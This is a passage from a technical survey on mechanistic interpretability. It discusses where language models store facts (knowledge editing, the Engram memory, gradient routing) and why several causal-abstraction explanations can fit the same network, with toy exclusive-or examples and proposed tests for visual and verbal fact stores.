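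$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\,h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

Only the third unit carries the signal, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is zero in any unpatched run. Suppose we run the network on $x=1$ and patch in the activity from a run on $x=5$, but only along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden units change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. This is the same output as an unpatched run on $x=5$, even though the third unit still holds 1.

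This can also happen in a language model. In GPT-2 Small, patching one learned direction in an MLP block removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name in a sentence, while patching the whole block had no such effect. The paper argues that ROME-style edits can also use dormant pathways, which would explain why they succeed in layers that do not store the fact.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to choose the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple "truthful" direction to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same to random heads usually had very little effect. These initial results looked like strong evidence that truthfulness depended on those 16 heads.

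They then searched for the best edit at each set of heads. Edits at the 16 chosen heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning across all the heads, but so did edits at many random sets of 16. Edits at five of 24 randomly chosen single heads worked just as well, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy. The original difference had come from a weak editing method. Truthfulness is a general tendency rather than a stored fact, so the result might not carry over to facts. But it shows that even when a very small edit succeeds, its location may not be special.

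### A memory with a known address

In an ordinary model, nobody knows what result a test of where information is stored should give. Some recent networks include a separate memory by design, so at least part of the answer is known.

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, added a memory called Engram to a mixture-of-experts model with 27 billion parameters in total. At each position, a fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens into addresses in large tables of learned vectors. If each word is one token, "Perito Moreno Glacier" always retrieves the same vectors, whatever the rest of the sentence. Leaving out some details, the model combines these into a vector $e$ and adds $\alpha W_V e$ to the residual stream, with

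$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h)\cdot\text{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $h$ is the current state and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The gate $\alpha$ lets the model ignore a retrieved vector that doesn't fit the context. It tends to open at the end of familiar names and phrases, such as "Alexander the Great".

When Cheng and colleagues switched off Engram, the trained model's memory, the model kept only 29–44% of its scores on factual benchmarks (29% on TriviaQA), but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the passage supplies the information. They concluded that Engram is the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

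They also warned of a "training-inference inconsistency", since the model had never learned to work without its memory, and some of the loss may come from that. For the same reason, they concentrated on the two groups of tasks at the extremes rather than on tasks that mix abilities, which makes the division look cleaner than it might be overall. The result is also only a single dissociation.

Another possibility is that the memory mainly helps the model recognise names. Ordinary models need several early layers to combine "Diana, Princess of Wales" into one person, and Cheng and colleagues argue that a model with Engram can skip this work. If so, switching the memory off could leave the model unable to identify a person whose biography is still in its other weights. The memory also helped with more than facts. Compared with a model of the same size that used the same amount of computation,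 Engram improved scores by 3.4 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 5.0 on a set of reasoning tasks.

In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) rewrote such a memory rather than switching it off. They used LongCat-Flash-Lite, another model with a memory addressed by short token sequences. Their method finds the change $b$ in the memory's output that would produce the new answer, then divides it among the stored vectors. It penalises changes to the vectors for short or common sequences, because many unrelated sentences also use them.

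For two sequences that occur together, the method minimises

$$\lVert u_1+u_2-b\rVert^2+\lambda_1\lVert u_1\rVert^2+\lambda_2\lVert u_2\rVert^2,$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the changes to the two vectors. Suppose the rare sequence "Perito Moreno Glacier" has a penalty of 0.1 and the shorter "Moreno Glacier" a penalty of 1. The solution is $u_1=\tfrac{10}{12}b$ and $u_2=\tfrac{1}{12}b$, so the rarer sequence takes ten times as much of the change.

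The table shows results after 2,000 edits in sequence. Higher scores are better, and the last column should stay close to its starting value.

| Weights changed | Method | New answer, edited wording | New answer, other wordings | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| Memory | EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |
| Memory, end of name only | Fine-tuning | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
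| Memory, all tokens | Fine-tuning | 93.9 | 40.7 | 66.6 |
| Experts | MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Backbone (outside the memory) | Fine-tuning | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 |

Changing the experts works as well as changing the memory on the edited wording, so success there is almost no evidence of where a fact is stored. Edits that changed only the memory entries used at the end of the name preserved unrelated facts best. But scores on other wordings depended heavily on the editing method. Two methods that edit the memory at the end of the name differed by almost 38 points, partly because one of them, EngramEdit, also generates alternative wordings and edits the sequences they use.

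Knowing the design also lets us predict where edits should fail. An edit should have no effect on a new wording that uses none of the edited sequences. Only about 2% of the test wordings used none of them, but these accounted for half of the failures. Over 92% of new errors on unrelated facts involved an edited sequence, but this is informative only if far fewer than 92% of unrelated questions use one.

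Cai and colleagues then disabled the changes for one fact at a time, and the model mostly lost the new answer. Disabling the same number of changes for other facts had no effect. The model therefore relies on the changes made for that fact to give the new answer, not on a general effect of 2,000 edits. This doesn't show that the memory held the original fact, because undoing any successful edit should bring back the old answer, wherever the model stored it.

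### Damaging contents and addresses separately

Storage and access are easier to separate when a network's memory has a distinct part for each. Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, trained small networks on about 40,000 invented facts. In the main design, a block of three layers runs four times and reads from a shared memory after each of the first three runs. The memory has 128 small MLPs, which hold its contents, and a router that selects which of them to use.

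The intact network recalled 99.8% of the facts. Removing the memory's contents reduced this to 2.0%, and removing only the router reduced it to 1.3%, although the router is about 0.15% of the memory's size. Someone who saw only these scores could not tell whether the contents or the router held the facts. Recall also fell to 20.6% on average without the backbone's MLP weights and collapsed without its attention weights, so a large drop is not unique to the memory.

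The size of the drop also depends on the method. When Niu blocked the memory's output, 33% of recall remained, compared with 2.0% when Niu removed the memory's contents. Niu cautions against comparing these two numbers directly, and the same caution seems wise for the 29–44% that Engram's model kept. Neither figure directly measures how much the rest of the network knows.

Partial damage to one store could also be mistaken for evidence of separate components. Removing a random quarter of the memory's contents left recall at 99.7% but lowered accuracy on new two-step questions from 80.7% to 52.4%. This single dissociation does not establish that separate components recall facts and combine them.

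Two-step questions are also a better test of edits. If an edit changes the glacier's recorded country to Chile, a model that uses the edited record should answer "Santiago" when asked for the capital of the glacier's country. Niu compared networks with and without the shared memory, and with ordinary or looped layers. The table shows how often a successful edit also produced the correct new answer to a two-step question, with the range over five training runs.

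| Layers | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0–3% | 71–96% |
| Looped | 4–30% | 78–92% |

Direct edits succeeded every time in the networks without a memory, so failed edits don't explain the difference. In the ordinary network without a memory, the edits didn't carry over to two-step questions, apparently because it had memorised those answers separately. It could answer two-step questions of the kind it had trained on but not new ones. The looped network had learned to combine facts, so its low score is harder to explain. Niu searched it less thoroughly than the memory for the best place to edit, so a better place may exist.

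As the ROME formula predicts, editing one fact changed other facts more often when their internal states were more similar to those of the edited fact. Among facts that used the same small MLP as the edited one, about 5% changed when the cosine similarity was below 0.2, compared with 50% when it was between 0.4 and 0.6.

How a memory finds its entries also affects what an edit can do. Niu's router reads the network's internal state, so it can look up a country that the network has worked out but not written down. LongCat's memory can only look up entries using words that appear in the text. This probably explains why EngramEdit was no better than ordinary fine-tuning when the model had to answer multi-step questions immediately, but was nearly three times as accurate as the best alternative when the model wrote out its reasoning. Once the model writes an intermediate name, the memory can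 retrieve the edited entry.

### Training knowledge into chosen weights

Researchers can create a known separation without a special memory by training a network so that what it learns about a subject stays in weights they chose in advance. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) did this in *Gradient Routing* by controlling which weights each training example could update. In one experiment, a network compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Training on images of 0–4 could shape only one half of these numbers, and training on images of 5–9 only the other half.

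To check the result, a second decoder was trained to rebuild every digit from the half reserved for 5–9. It rebuilt those digits well but produced nearly the same image for all the others. Training on different digits alone would not have produced this separation, because a network trained on only one group could also compress and rebuild the other with little error.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method and applied it to language models with 64 million and 254 million parameters. In each layer, they reserved 64 MLP units and one of the 32 attention heads for a subject they planned to remove, either Spanish or biology. Examples labelled as that subject could update only the reserved weights. While training on some of the other examples, they set the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. Unlabelled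 examples could update everything. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

This largely avoids the problem Cheng and colleagues warned about, because the network was trained in the same state in which it is tested. If it then does badly on biology and well on history, an unfamiliar state is probably not the cause.

Some knowledge may still reach the other weights, especially when Spanish text has no label. Shilov and colleagues measured this leakage by how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to see to do equally well. In one case, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens taught the remaining weights about as much as 965,000 tokens would teach an ordinary model, a leakage of 0.7%. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more. Unlabelled Spanish still mostly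 updated the reserved weights, perhaps because the network was already using them for Spanish.

Retraining gave further evidence that the biology knowledge was gone and not just hard to reach. The model needed 350 steps of retraining to match a normally trained model on biology, the same number as a model that had never seen articles on biology or closely related subjects. A model that had learned biology normally and then had a standard unlearning method applied needed only 50, so it had probably kept much of its knowledge. Shilov and colleagues measured knowledge by how well the models predicted text, which may not match how well they would answer questions.

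### Calibrating a test on known cases

Researchers can check a test on networks built with a known separation before using it on an ordinary model. A trustworthy test should detect that separation and should not detect one in networks that have none. The second requirement is easy to neglect, but it matters because some intervention tests can give perfect scores even on untrained networks.

Direct editing fails the second requirement because it works at least as well on Niu's networks without a memory as on those with one. A large drop in recall after damage is also a poor guide, since damage to any major part of Niu's main network caused one. Checking whether an edit carries over to two-step questions works much better, and it separated every network with a memory from every network without one. Retraining after removal also distinguished a model that had never learned biology from one whose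 knowledge of it had only been suppressed. Researchers could try Peng and colleagues' reset-and-recovery test and Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit on the same networks.

A test's success on a built network is limited evidence that it will work on ordinary models. Niu's facts have almost no structure beyond the links between them, and each mostly depends on one of the memory's small MLPs. An ordinary model may spread a fact over many layers that also do other work, and a test that finds a clear boundary could miss a blurred one or report one that isn't there. Cloud and colleagues note that it is very difficult to find the exact part of a network responsible for a task after training. Failure on a built network is stronger evidence, because if a test misses a store that the builders put there, or finds one where they know there is none, there is little reason to believe its results on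 a model whose structure nobody knows.

Shilov and colleagues' method could narrow the gap between networks built to separate information and ordinary ones. Researchers could train a series of models with less and less of the Spanish text labelled, so that they range from almost complete separation to none, and measure the leakage in each. They could then see whether a test's score falls as the separation weakens, and at what point the test stops detecting it.

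## Can two different accounts pass the same intervention tests?

Even when researchers can change any activation in a network, several explanations may fit all their results. Some differ only in wording, while others imply different results for an experiment nobody has run. To tell these cases apart, we need to define exactly what it means for an explanation to fit a network.

### One swap by hand

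The usual statement is causal abstraction, which maps the network's states to the variables of a proposed algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition for a fit as

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The map $\tau$ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and $\omega$ translates interventions. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and run the algorithm. Both must give the same answer.

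Take a network that computes exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden units and an output:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2), \qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_2-x_1), \qquad y=h_1+h_2.$$

We count the answer as 1 if $y$ is above one half. The proposed algorithm has two variables. $P$ is true if only the first input is 1, $Q$ is true if only the second input is 1, and the answer is "$P$ or $Q$". The mapping assigns $P$ to $h_1$ and $Q$ to $h_2$.

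An interchange intervention patches an activation from a source run into a base run. Let the source be (1, 0), where $h_1=1$, and the base (0, 1), where $h_1=0$ and $h_2=1$. With the source's $h_1$ in the base run, both hidden units are 1 and $y=2$, so the network answers 1. In the algorithm, the source makes $P$ true and the base makes $Q$ true, so "$P$ or $Q$" is also 1, which matches the network's answer.

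*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of addition in a Llama model, uses the standard score for such tests, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). IIA is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. Our network has four possible inputs, so each hidden unit has 16 pairs of base and source inputs. The network gives the predicted answer after all 32 swaps, so the IIA is 100%.

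Suppose someone accepts $P$ and $Q$ but thinks the last step is exclusive-or instead of "or". No ordinary input makes $P$ and $Q$ true together, so the two algorithms always give the same answer, and no test of behaviour can separate them. The swap above separates them, because exclusive-or predicts 0 and the network outputs 1. But a wrong algorithm can still have a high IIA. Only this swap and its mirror image distinguish the two algorithms, and exclusive-or fails both, yet it matches the network on the other 30 of the 32 swaps, for an IIA of 94%.

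*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) shows that a network's behaviour on ordinary runs does not always determine how it responds to swaps. The networks in this study solved a logic task with images of handwritten digits. Any explanation based only on ordinary runs, however many an auditor had recorded, would mispredict at least 36% of the swaps, on average, for some network that fitted the record.

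### Four places where uniqueness fails

Intervening on a network rules out more explanations than observing its behaviour does, but more than one may still remain. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on Boolean functions such as exclusive-or. The networks were small enough for them to list and test every candidate explanation.

They tried both usual strategies. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what it computes. The other is to choose an algorithm and then search the network for it, using IIA as the criterion. Neither strategy gave a unique answer at any stage. The examples in the right-hand column use the exclusive-or network above, with small additions.

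| What researchers look for | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit | Several reproduce the behaviour | If each hidden unit has a copy, 9 of the 16 sets of units work |
| A reading of one circuit | Several fit its activations | Eight readings fit $h_1$ and $h_2$ |
| An algorithm | Several align with the network | "$P$ or $Q$" on the two units, or the finished answer on their sum |
| A location for one algorithm | Several work | If a second layer copies $h_1$ and $h_2$, $P$ fits in either layer |

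The eight readings arise because a high value of $h_1$ can stand for "$P$ is true" or for "not-$P$ is false", and likewise for $h_2$ and $Q$. That gives four ways to label the units. Under each labeling, the last step can be read as either "or" or exclusive-or, because the two never differ on ordinary inputs.

These eight readings are two different accounts of the network, each worded in four ways, because relabelling true as false changes no prediction. One swap is enough to decide between the two. Counting the surviving explanations can therefore greatly overstate how many different accounts remain.

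Méloux and colleagues found that the problem persisted in larger networks, and when they varied the length of training, added noise or trained a network on several tasks. They suggest using stricter criteria, or several criteria together. They also note that people need a unique explanation if they want to understand a network, but may not if they only want to predict or control it.

A 2026 workshop paper, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, examined what conditions produce equivalent circuits, again in small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Larger hidden layers led to many more equivalent circuits. Methods that encourage a network to use fewer connections or more distinct directions were only weakly related to uniqueness. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway with more and more redundant circuits, so here too, separate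 circuits need not mean separate mechanisms.

### Several circuits in pretrained models

Language models are too large to test every explanation, but researchers can test every part of a small group of neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this with two-step questions, such as a riddle that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to the answer, Scar. Patching 12 chosen neurons with their activations from the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") made three small models prefer the intermediate answer on most questions, while patching 12 random neurons never did.

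Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In Qwen3-1.7B, four neurons were enough to change the preferred answer from Scar to Simba. On 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B, there were two subsets with no neuron in common that could each change the preferred answer.

This is weaker evidence of duplicate mechanisms than it appears. Among questions where the model only slightly preferred the right answer, 13 of 15 had such separate subsets, compared with 4 of 13 where the preference was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between these groups after looking at some of the data, but the pattern makes sense. If a model is close to changing its answer, many small interventions will change it, whether or not the neurons they alter normally carry the answer.

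In another of Yavuz's experiments, two rival accounts passed the same four checks. Setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, the 12 neurons' individual effects added up neatly, and the result held for new questions. These results would be expected whether the neurons carried information about the capital or supplied a constant signal that the model needs to answer at all. The second account seems to be right. Replacing the neurons' activations with those from a question about another country changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question.

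*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports circuits in language models that perform the same task well but overlap very little. One circuit has only three connections, and the model still performs the task when any one of them is removed. The paper argues that we should expect such circuits because even 100 connections have about $10^{30}$ subsets, so some very different subsets must add up to almost the same output vector. If the model scores the right answer well above the alternatives, the small difference between those vectors doesn't change the answer.

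Looking for the smallest circuit can remove much of this ambiguity. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from each other only in their random starting point. The models had to complete a sentence with the right person's name, and the study looked for the smallest set of attention heads that, when swapped, made the answer follow the source sentence. GPT-2 small needed three heads. Each of the other models needed two, and exactly one of the roughly 10,000 possible pairs worked. However, the size of the smallest circuit depends on how often a swap must succeed. At a stricter threshold, some of the five models needed two heads and others needed three.

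### When any algorithm fits any network

So far, the mapping has assigned variables to units or to simple sums of units, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, then under five assumptions every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs it.

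We can see why by adding a third hidden unit, $h_3=x_1$, which the output ignores. The four inputs now produce four different hidden states:

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

One algorithm copies the first input into a variable $M$ and later computes the exclusive-or of $M$ and $x_2$. This is a false description of the network, because nothing after the hidden layer uses $h_3$. Swapping $h_3$ alone never changes the answer, so the algorithm fails the test.

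A free mapping can make the algorithm pass by giving each hidden state the label of the input that produced it. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 0). Swapping $M$ changes the base's label to (1, 1). The mapping converts this label back into its hidden state, (0, 0, 1), and the network answers 0, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap also gives the predicted answer. But the mapping computes the exclusive-or of the new $M$ and $x_2$ when it sets $h_1$ and $h_2$ to match the new label.

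Testing some algorithms requires combinations of values that no input produces. For example, an algorithm might store $Z$, which is true if both inputs are 1, and output 1 if at least one input is 1 and $Z$ is false. If we set $Z$ to true in a run on (0, 1), the algorithm outputs 0. The mapping can assign this impossible combination to any unused hidden state that also gives 0, such as (0, 0, 7).

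The assumptions ensure that these tricks are always available.

| Assumption | Role in the argument |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be listed one by one | Leaves unused states, since activations vary continuously |
| No layer loses any information about the input | Lets the mapping label each state with its input |
| Some activation at each layer can produce any answer | Gives the mapping a state for every prediction |
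| The algorithm's steps fit the order of the layers, with a spare neuron in each layer | Leaves room for the variables and for the rest of the information |
| The network performs the task correctly | Makes the algorithm and the network agree when nobody intervenes |

The original two-unit network violates the second assumption. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both produce the hidden state (0, 0), so no mapping can recover $x_1$ from it. Sutter and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers almost surely satisfy this assumption. The proof assumes unlimited numerical precision, whereas real computers round.

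After proving that such mappings exist, they trained some. One task was to decide whether the vectors in two pairs are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. On a small network with random weights, the most complex mapping reached an IIA of over 80%, compared with 50% for chance, with an algorithm that checks each pair for equality and compares the results.

In another task, Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person mentioned. The algorithm's single variable recorded the order of the names. Non-linear mappings gave near-perfect scores on untrained models of every size, although these models can't do the task and so fall outside the theorem's assumptions. The mappings also fitted the algorithm to the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

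The mapping in the proof in effect contains an entry for every case. A mapping that had only memorised its training examples should fail on new ones, but the mappings that Sutter and colleagues trained also worked on unseen test data, so memorisation is unlikely to explain these scores. They failed only when the test sentences used names that never appeared in training. The mapping, itself a neural network with up to eight layers, had probably learned to do the task for the names in its training data. An untrained model preserves enough information about the sentence for this to work.

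A proof that a mapping exists also doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it. An algorithm that first copies one of the vectors stayed at about 50% with every kind of mapping. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear mapping was too small to find the right solution.

### Which mappings should count?

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear mappings, because a later layer can read a linear direction with a single weighted sum, which makes the information easy for the network to use. In the largest Pythia model, linear scores rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible mapping scored nearly 100% from the start. Geiger and colleagues add that nobody has yet found a pretrained language model that stores a causal variable in a non-linear form.

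The absence of known cases is weak evidence, however, because most researchers have searched only with linear methods. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that store a sequence in "onion" form, which a linear search would miss. A vector's direction encodes the symbol, and its size encodes the symbol's position. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have no principled way to choose between a simple mapping that may miss real structure and a complex one that may show structure the network doesn't have.

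Linear mappings can also make a network appear to have structure that it lacks. Their IIA was sometimes higher than the Pythia model's own accuracy on the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some linear mappings combine causally unrelated features so that they behave like the variable the researcher expected. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Mappings limited to rotations made such errors less likely but failed on tasks that needed more flexibility.

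Geiger and colleagues prefer not to ban any mapping in advance. If an unrestricted mapping lets us control the network in the way the algorithm predicts, they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm, but they deny that this makes the algorithm a good explanation. A good explanation should also predict what happens in cases we haven't tested.

Their example is a child who can tell whether two shapes match in the same way as two faces do. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, the child should also succeed with a pair of arrows. If the child fails with arrows, the internal state we took to mean "these two are the same" meant something narrower.

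This also affects what we can say a network represents. Geiger and colleagues adopt the view that part of a system represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the part can be wrong. In our three-unit network, $h_3$ carries information about $x_1$, but the output doesn't use it. A free mapping makes the network appear to use a stored copy of $x_1$, because the mapping determines what counts as changing the copy. How strict the three conditions are therefore depends on which mappings we allow.

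Predicting new cases is a better standard than IIA alone, but its value depends on how much those cases differ from the ones used to train the mapping. Mappings for untrained models passed on new sentences but failed on new names, so an explanation of a network that couldn't do the task would have passed a test on ordinary held-out data. Researchers should at least test a mapping on material that shares the algorithm's structure but none of the mapping's training vocabulary.

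### Same answers, different causes

The philosopher Martin Davies, who also defended double dissociations, developed a different standard in 1990 that requires a particular causal structure inside the system. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies Davies's account of "tacit knowledge" to language models.

Two networks might both complete sentences about the Eiffel Tower's location with "Paris". In one, a single internal cause contributes to all these answers. The other has memorised each sentence separately. They may behave identically, but on Davies's account only the first has tacit knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. An intervention can distinguish them, since changing the common cause should change every answer, while changing one memorised sentence should change only the answer to that sentence.

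Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his conditions. The same word produces different activations in different contexts, so a network may have no way to route related inputs to the same cause. Budding replies that the activations need only be similar. As preliminary evidence, Budding cites ROME edits, which often change a model's answers to reworded versions of the edited question as well as to the original.

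The reply is reasonable, but the edits don't show a common record. Suppose a network has memorised ten sentences about the tower, and all ten depend on how it processes the tower's name. An edit at the name could redirect all ten answers at once because the ten separate memories share a route. Rewording is also an easy test, since successful edits to Niu's ordinary network without a memory almost never carried over to two-step questions.

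He and colleagues built two systems that produce the same behaviour through different causes. One is a network of four noisy units with feedback loops, and the other is a chain without loops. At a fixed delay, both have the same probability of each output for every input, so no number of trials that record only the input and output at that delay can distinguish them. Recording one internal unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds in about four.

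Different accounts can also fit the same data when only part of a network is accessible. In a related network with two unrecorded hidden units, recordings of any length depended only on the product of those units' reliabilities. Reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 would therefore look the same as 0.64 and 0.5. A single intervention on one of the units removes the ambiguity.

### A test for redescription

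Two accounts need more than a reversible translation between them to count as redescriptions of each other, as an example from Geiger and colleagues shows. A translation alone might seem sufficient because an algorithm that fits a network also fits any reversible translation of that network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this follows from the fact that reversible translations can be combined with other exact mappings.

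Two circuits take two pairs of binary inputs and return true when both pairs match or neither does. Circuit A has one wire for "the first pair matches" and another for "the second pair matches", and compares the two. Circuit B also has a wire for "the first pair matches", but its other wire carries the final answer, computed directly from the four inputs, and the output copies that wire.

We can translate every state of B into a state of A. The second pair matches exactly when B's two wires have the same value. For example, with inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, the wires are 1 and 0 in both A and B. B's wires differ, and the second pair indeed doesn't match.

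But if we hold the first wire at 0, the circuits behave differently. In A, both wires are now 0, so they agree and the output changes from 0 to 1. In B, the output stays at 0 because it never depended on that wire. Geiger and colleagues can still translate A's intervention into B, but only as a larger operation that also replaces the rule for B's second wire. If A and B are two accounts of one physical circuit, an engineer could find out which is right by holding the first wire at 0 and checking whether the output changes.

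A usable test therefore has to keep track of what the experimenter physically does. Two accounts are redescriptions if there is a one-to-one translation $\tau$ between their states and a one-to-one translation $\omega$ between their interventions, such that

$$\tau(\text{Run}_1(i)) = \text{Run}_2(\omega(i))$$

for every intervention $i$, and if $i$ and $\omega(i)$ always describe the same physical change to the network. Anderson's picture and propositional models satisfy the equation if we may choose $\omega$ freely, but they fail the last condition, because blanking part of a grid and deleting a statement are different physical changes.

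If the translation between two accounts works in only one direction, one account is a simplification of the other. For example, "The sum of the hidden units carries the answer" simplifies "$P$ or $Q$", so the two accounts are compatible but not equivalent. Many of the algorithms that fit one network may be related in this way.

He and colleagues provide a way to measure how far apart two accounts are. For a claim about a mechanism, they define $D^*$ as the evidence per trial that separates the true mechanism from the closest one that would make the claim false, using the best mix of the allowed experiments. To establish the claim with an error rate of $\alpha$, a researcher needs on average at least

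$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. For an error rate of 5%, that is about 300 trials if $D^*$ is 0.01. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of trials is enough. For a pair of redescriptions, the evidence per trial is zero whatever experiments we allow. For rivals it may be zero in every experiment so far, but some possible experiment makes it positive.

### Three pairs of accounts

Rotating the coordinates only redescribes the activations, because any change to an activation is the same physical change in either set of coordinates. Claiming that a particular coordinate has a special role goes beyond redescription. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* notes that exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where a network represents each variable, so a claim about location needs separate support.

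Two researchers who identify different circuits in the same network may disagree or may both be right, depending on what they claim about those circuits. For example, we could add a copy of each hidden unit to the exclusive-or network, so that the output adds all four. One researcher identifies the circuit as $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the other identifies it as their copies. If each claims only that their own two units are enough when the others are silenced, both are right. If each claims that the network depends on their own units, they disagree about what happens when we silence $h_1$ and present (1, 0). The first predicts a wrong answer and the second predicts a right one.

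The network answers correctly, and it also does so when we silence the copy of $h_1$ instead. Both claims are therefore false, because either unit is enough. Swaps also show this. Suppose we assign $P$ to $h_1$ alone, take (1, 0) as the base and copy in $h_1$ from (0, 0). The algorithm then predicts 0, but the network still answers 1. The two match under swaps only when we assign $P$ to $h_1$ and its copy together. Causal abstraction can therefore settle some disputes that testing whether a circuit is sufficient cannot.

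The one-store and two-store accounts are rivals. With two stores, a model could have Argentina in its record for the glacier's name and Chile in its record for the photograph. A single record has no corresponding state, so the two accounts can't be translated one-to-one into each other.

Someone who believes in one store could try to translate between the two accounts by adding a correction to the photograph route that changes Argentina to Chile for this glacier. The record and the correction together then have as many possible states as two records. But a route with a separate correction for every landmark is a store of facts about landmarks. The physical predictions also differ, as they did for circuits A and B, because rewriting a shared record should change both answers, while rewriting one of two records should change only one answer.

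Interchange interventions alone may not distinguish between these accounts, because they change activations but not weights. Suppose a swap at some late layer changes the answers to both the photograph question and the name question. If the model has one store, that layer could be carrying what the model read from its single record. If it has two stores, the layer could be where the outputs of both records arrive. Both accounts would pass with an IIA of 100%, even though rewriting a record would have different effects under each.

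## What evidence would separate the accounts that remain?

Swapping activations may not show whether a model has one record of a glacier's country or two, but several tests together could. Researchers might claim that a vision-language model stores visual and verbal facts separately. The strongest form of this claim, which we can call full separation, is that photographs and names lead to different records and that the two paths share no components that deal with landmarks.

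Three rival accounts fit much of the same evidence. On the two-route account, the model has one record of each fact and can reach it from a photograph or from a name. On the difficulty account, the model also has one record, and questions that use a photograph rely on the same components as questions that use a name, but the photograph questions fail sooner when some of those components are missing. On the shared-output account, the model has separate visual and verbal records, and answers from both pass through the same late components. This account differs from full separation only in what happens after the model has found the fact.

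### Four tests

For the ablation test, researchers neutralise many sets of components and plot photograph scores against name scores, as in state-trace analysis.

In the editing test, researchers train the model to answer "Chile" when asked which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in. They then ask the same question with a photograph of the glacier in place of its name, and ask about other Argentine landmarks, such as the mountain Aconcagua.

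For the swapping test, researchers first use text alone to teach the model an invented code number for each landmark. They then run the model on a photograph of the glacier and copy the activations that represent the glacier into a run on another landmark's name, trying each layer in turn. In this second run, they prompt the model for either the landmark's country or its code.

The relearning test uses 200 facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years in which bridges and towers opened. Researchers train the model on questions that identify each subject by name until it no longer gives these facts. They then retrain it on 100 of the facts, again using names, and test it on the other 100 using names and photographs. As in Peng and colleagues' reset-and-recovery test, any of the other 100 facts that return must have survived the removal.

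The entries below are deductions from the four accounts, not experimental findings.

| Test | Full separation | Two routes | Difficulty | Shared output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Crossover, with no landmark component that serves both | Crossover, and some components serve both | No crossover | Crossover, and some components serve both |
| Editing by name | Photograph answer stays the same | Both answers change, but Aconcagua's doesn't | Both answers change, but Aconcagua's doesn't | Photograph answer stays the same, or Aconcagua's changes too |
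| Swapping from photograph to name | Neither country nor code transfers | Both transfer | Both transfer, less reliably | Country transfers, code doesn't |
| Relearning the other 100 facts | Lost by name, intact by photograph | Lost both ways if erased; if only the name route was blocked, intact by photograph and recovered by name | Lost together, recovered together | Lost by name, intact by photograph, unless the removal blocked the output |
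| **Result that would sink the account** | Training by name changes photograph answers by more than general damage would | Facts stay lost by name after retraining, but photographs still elicit them | A crossover too large to be chance | Facts removed by name are gone for photographs too, even after retraining |

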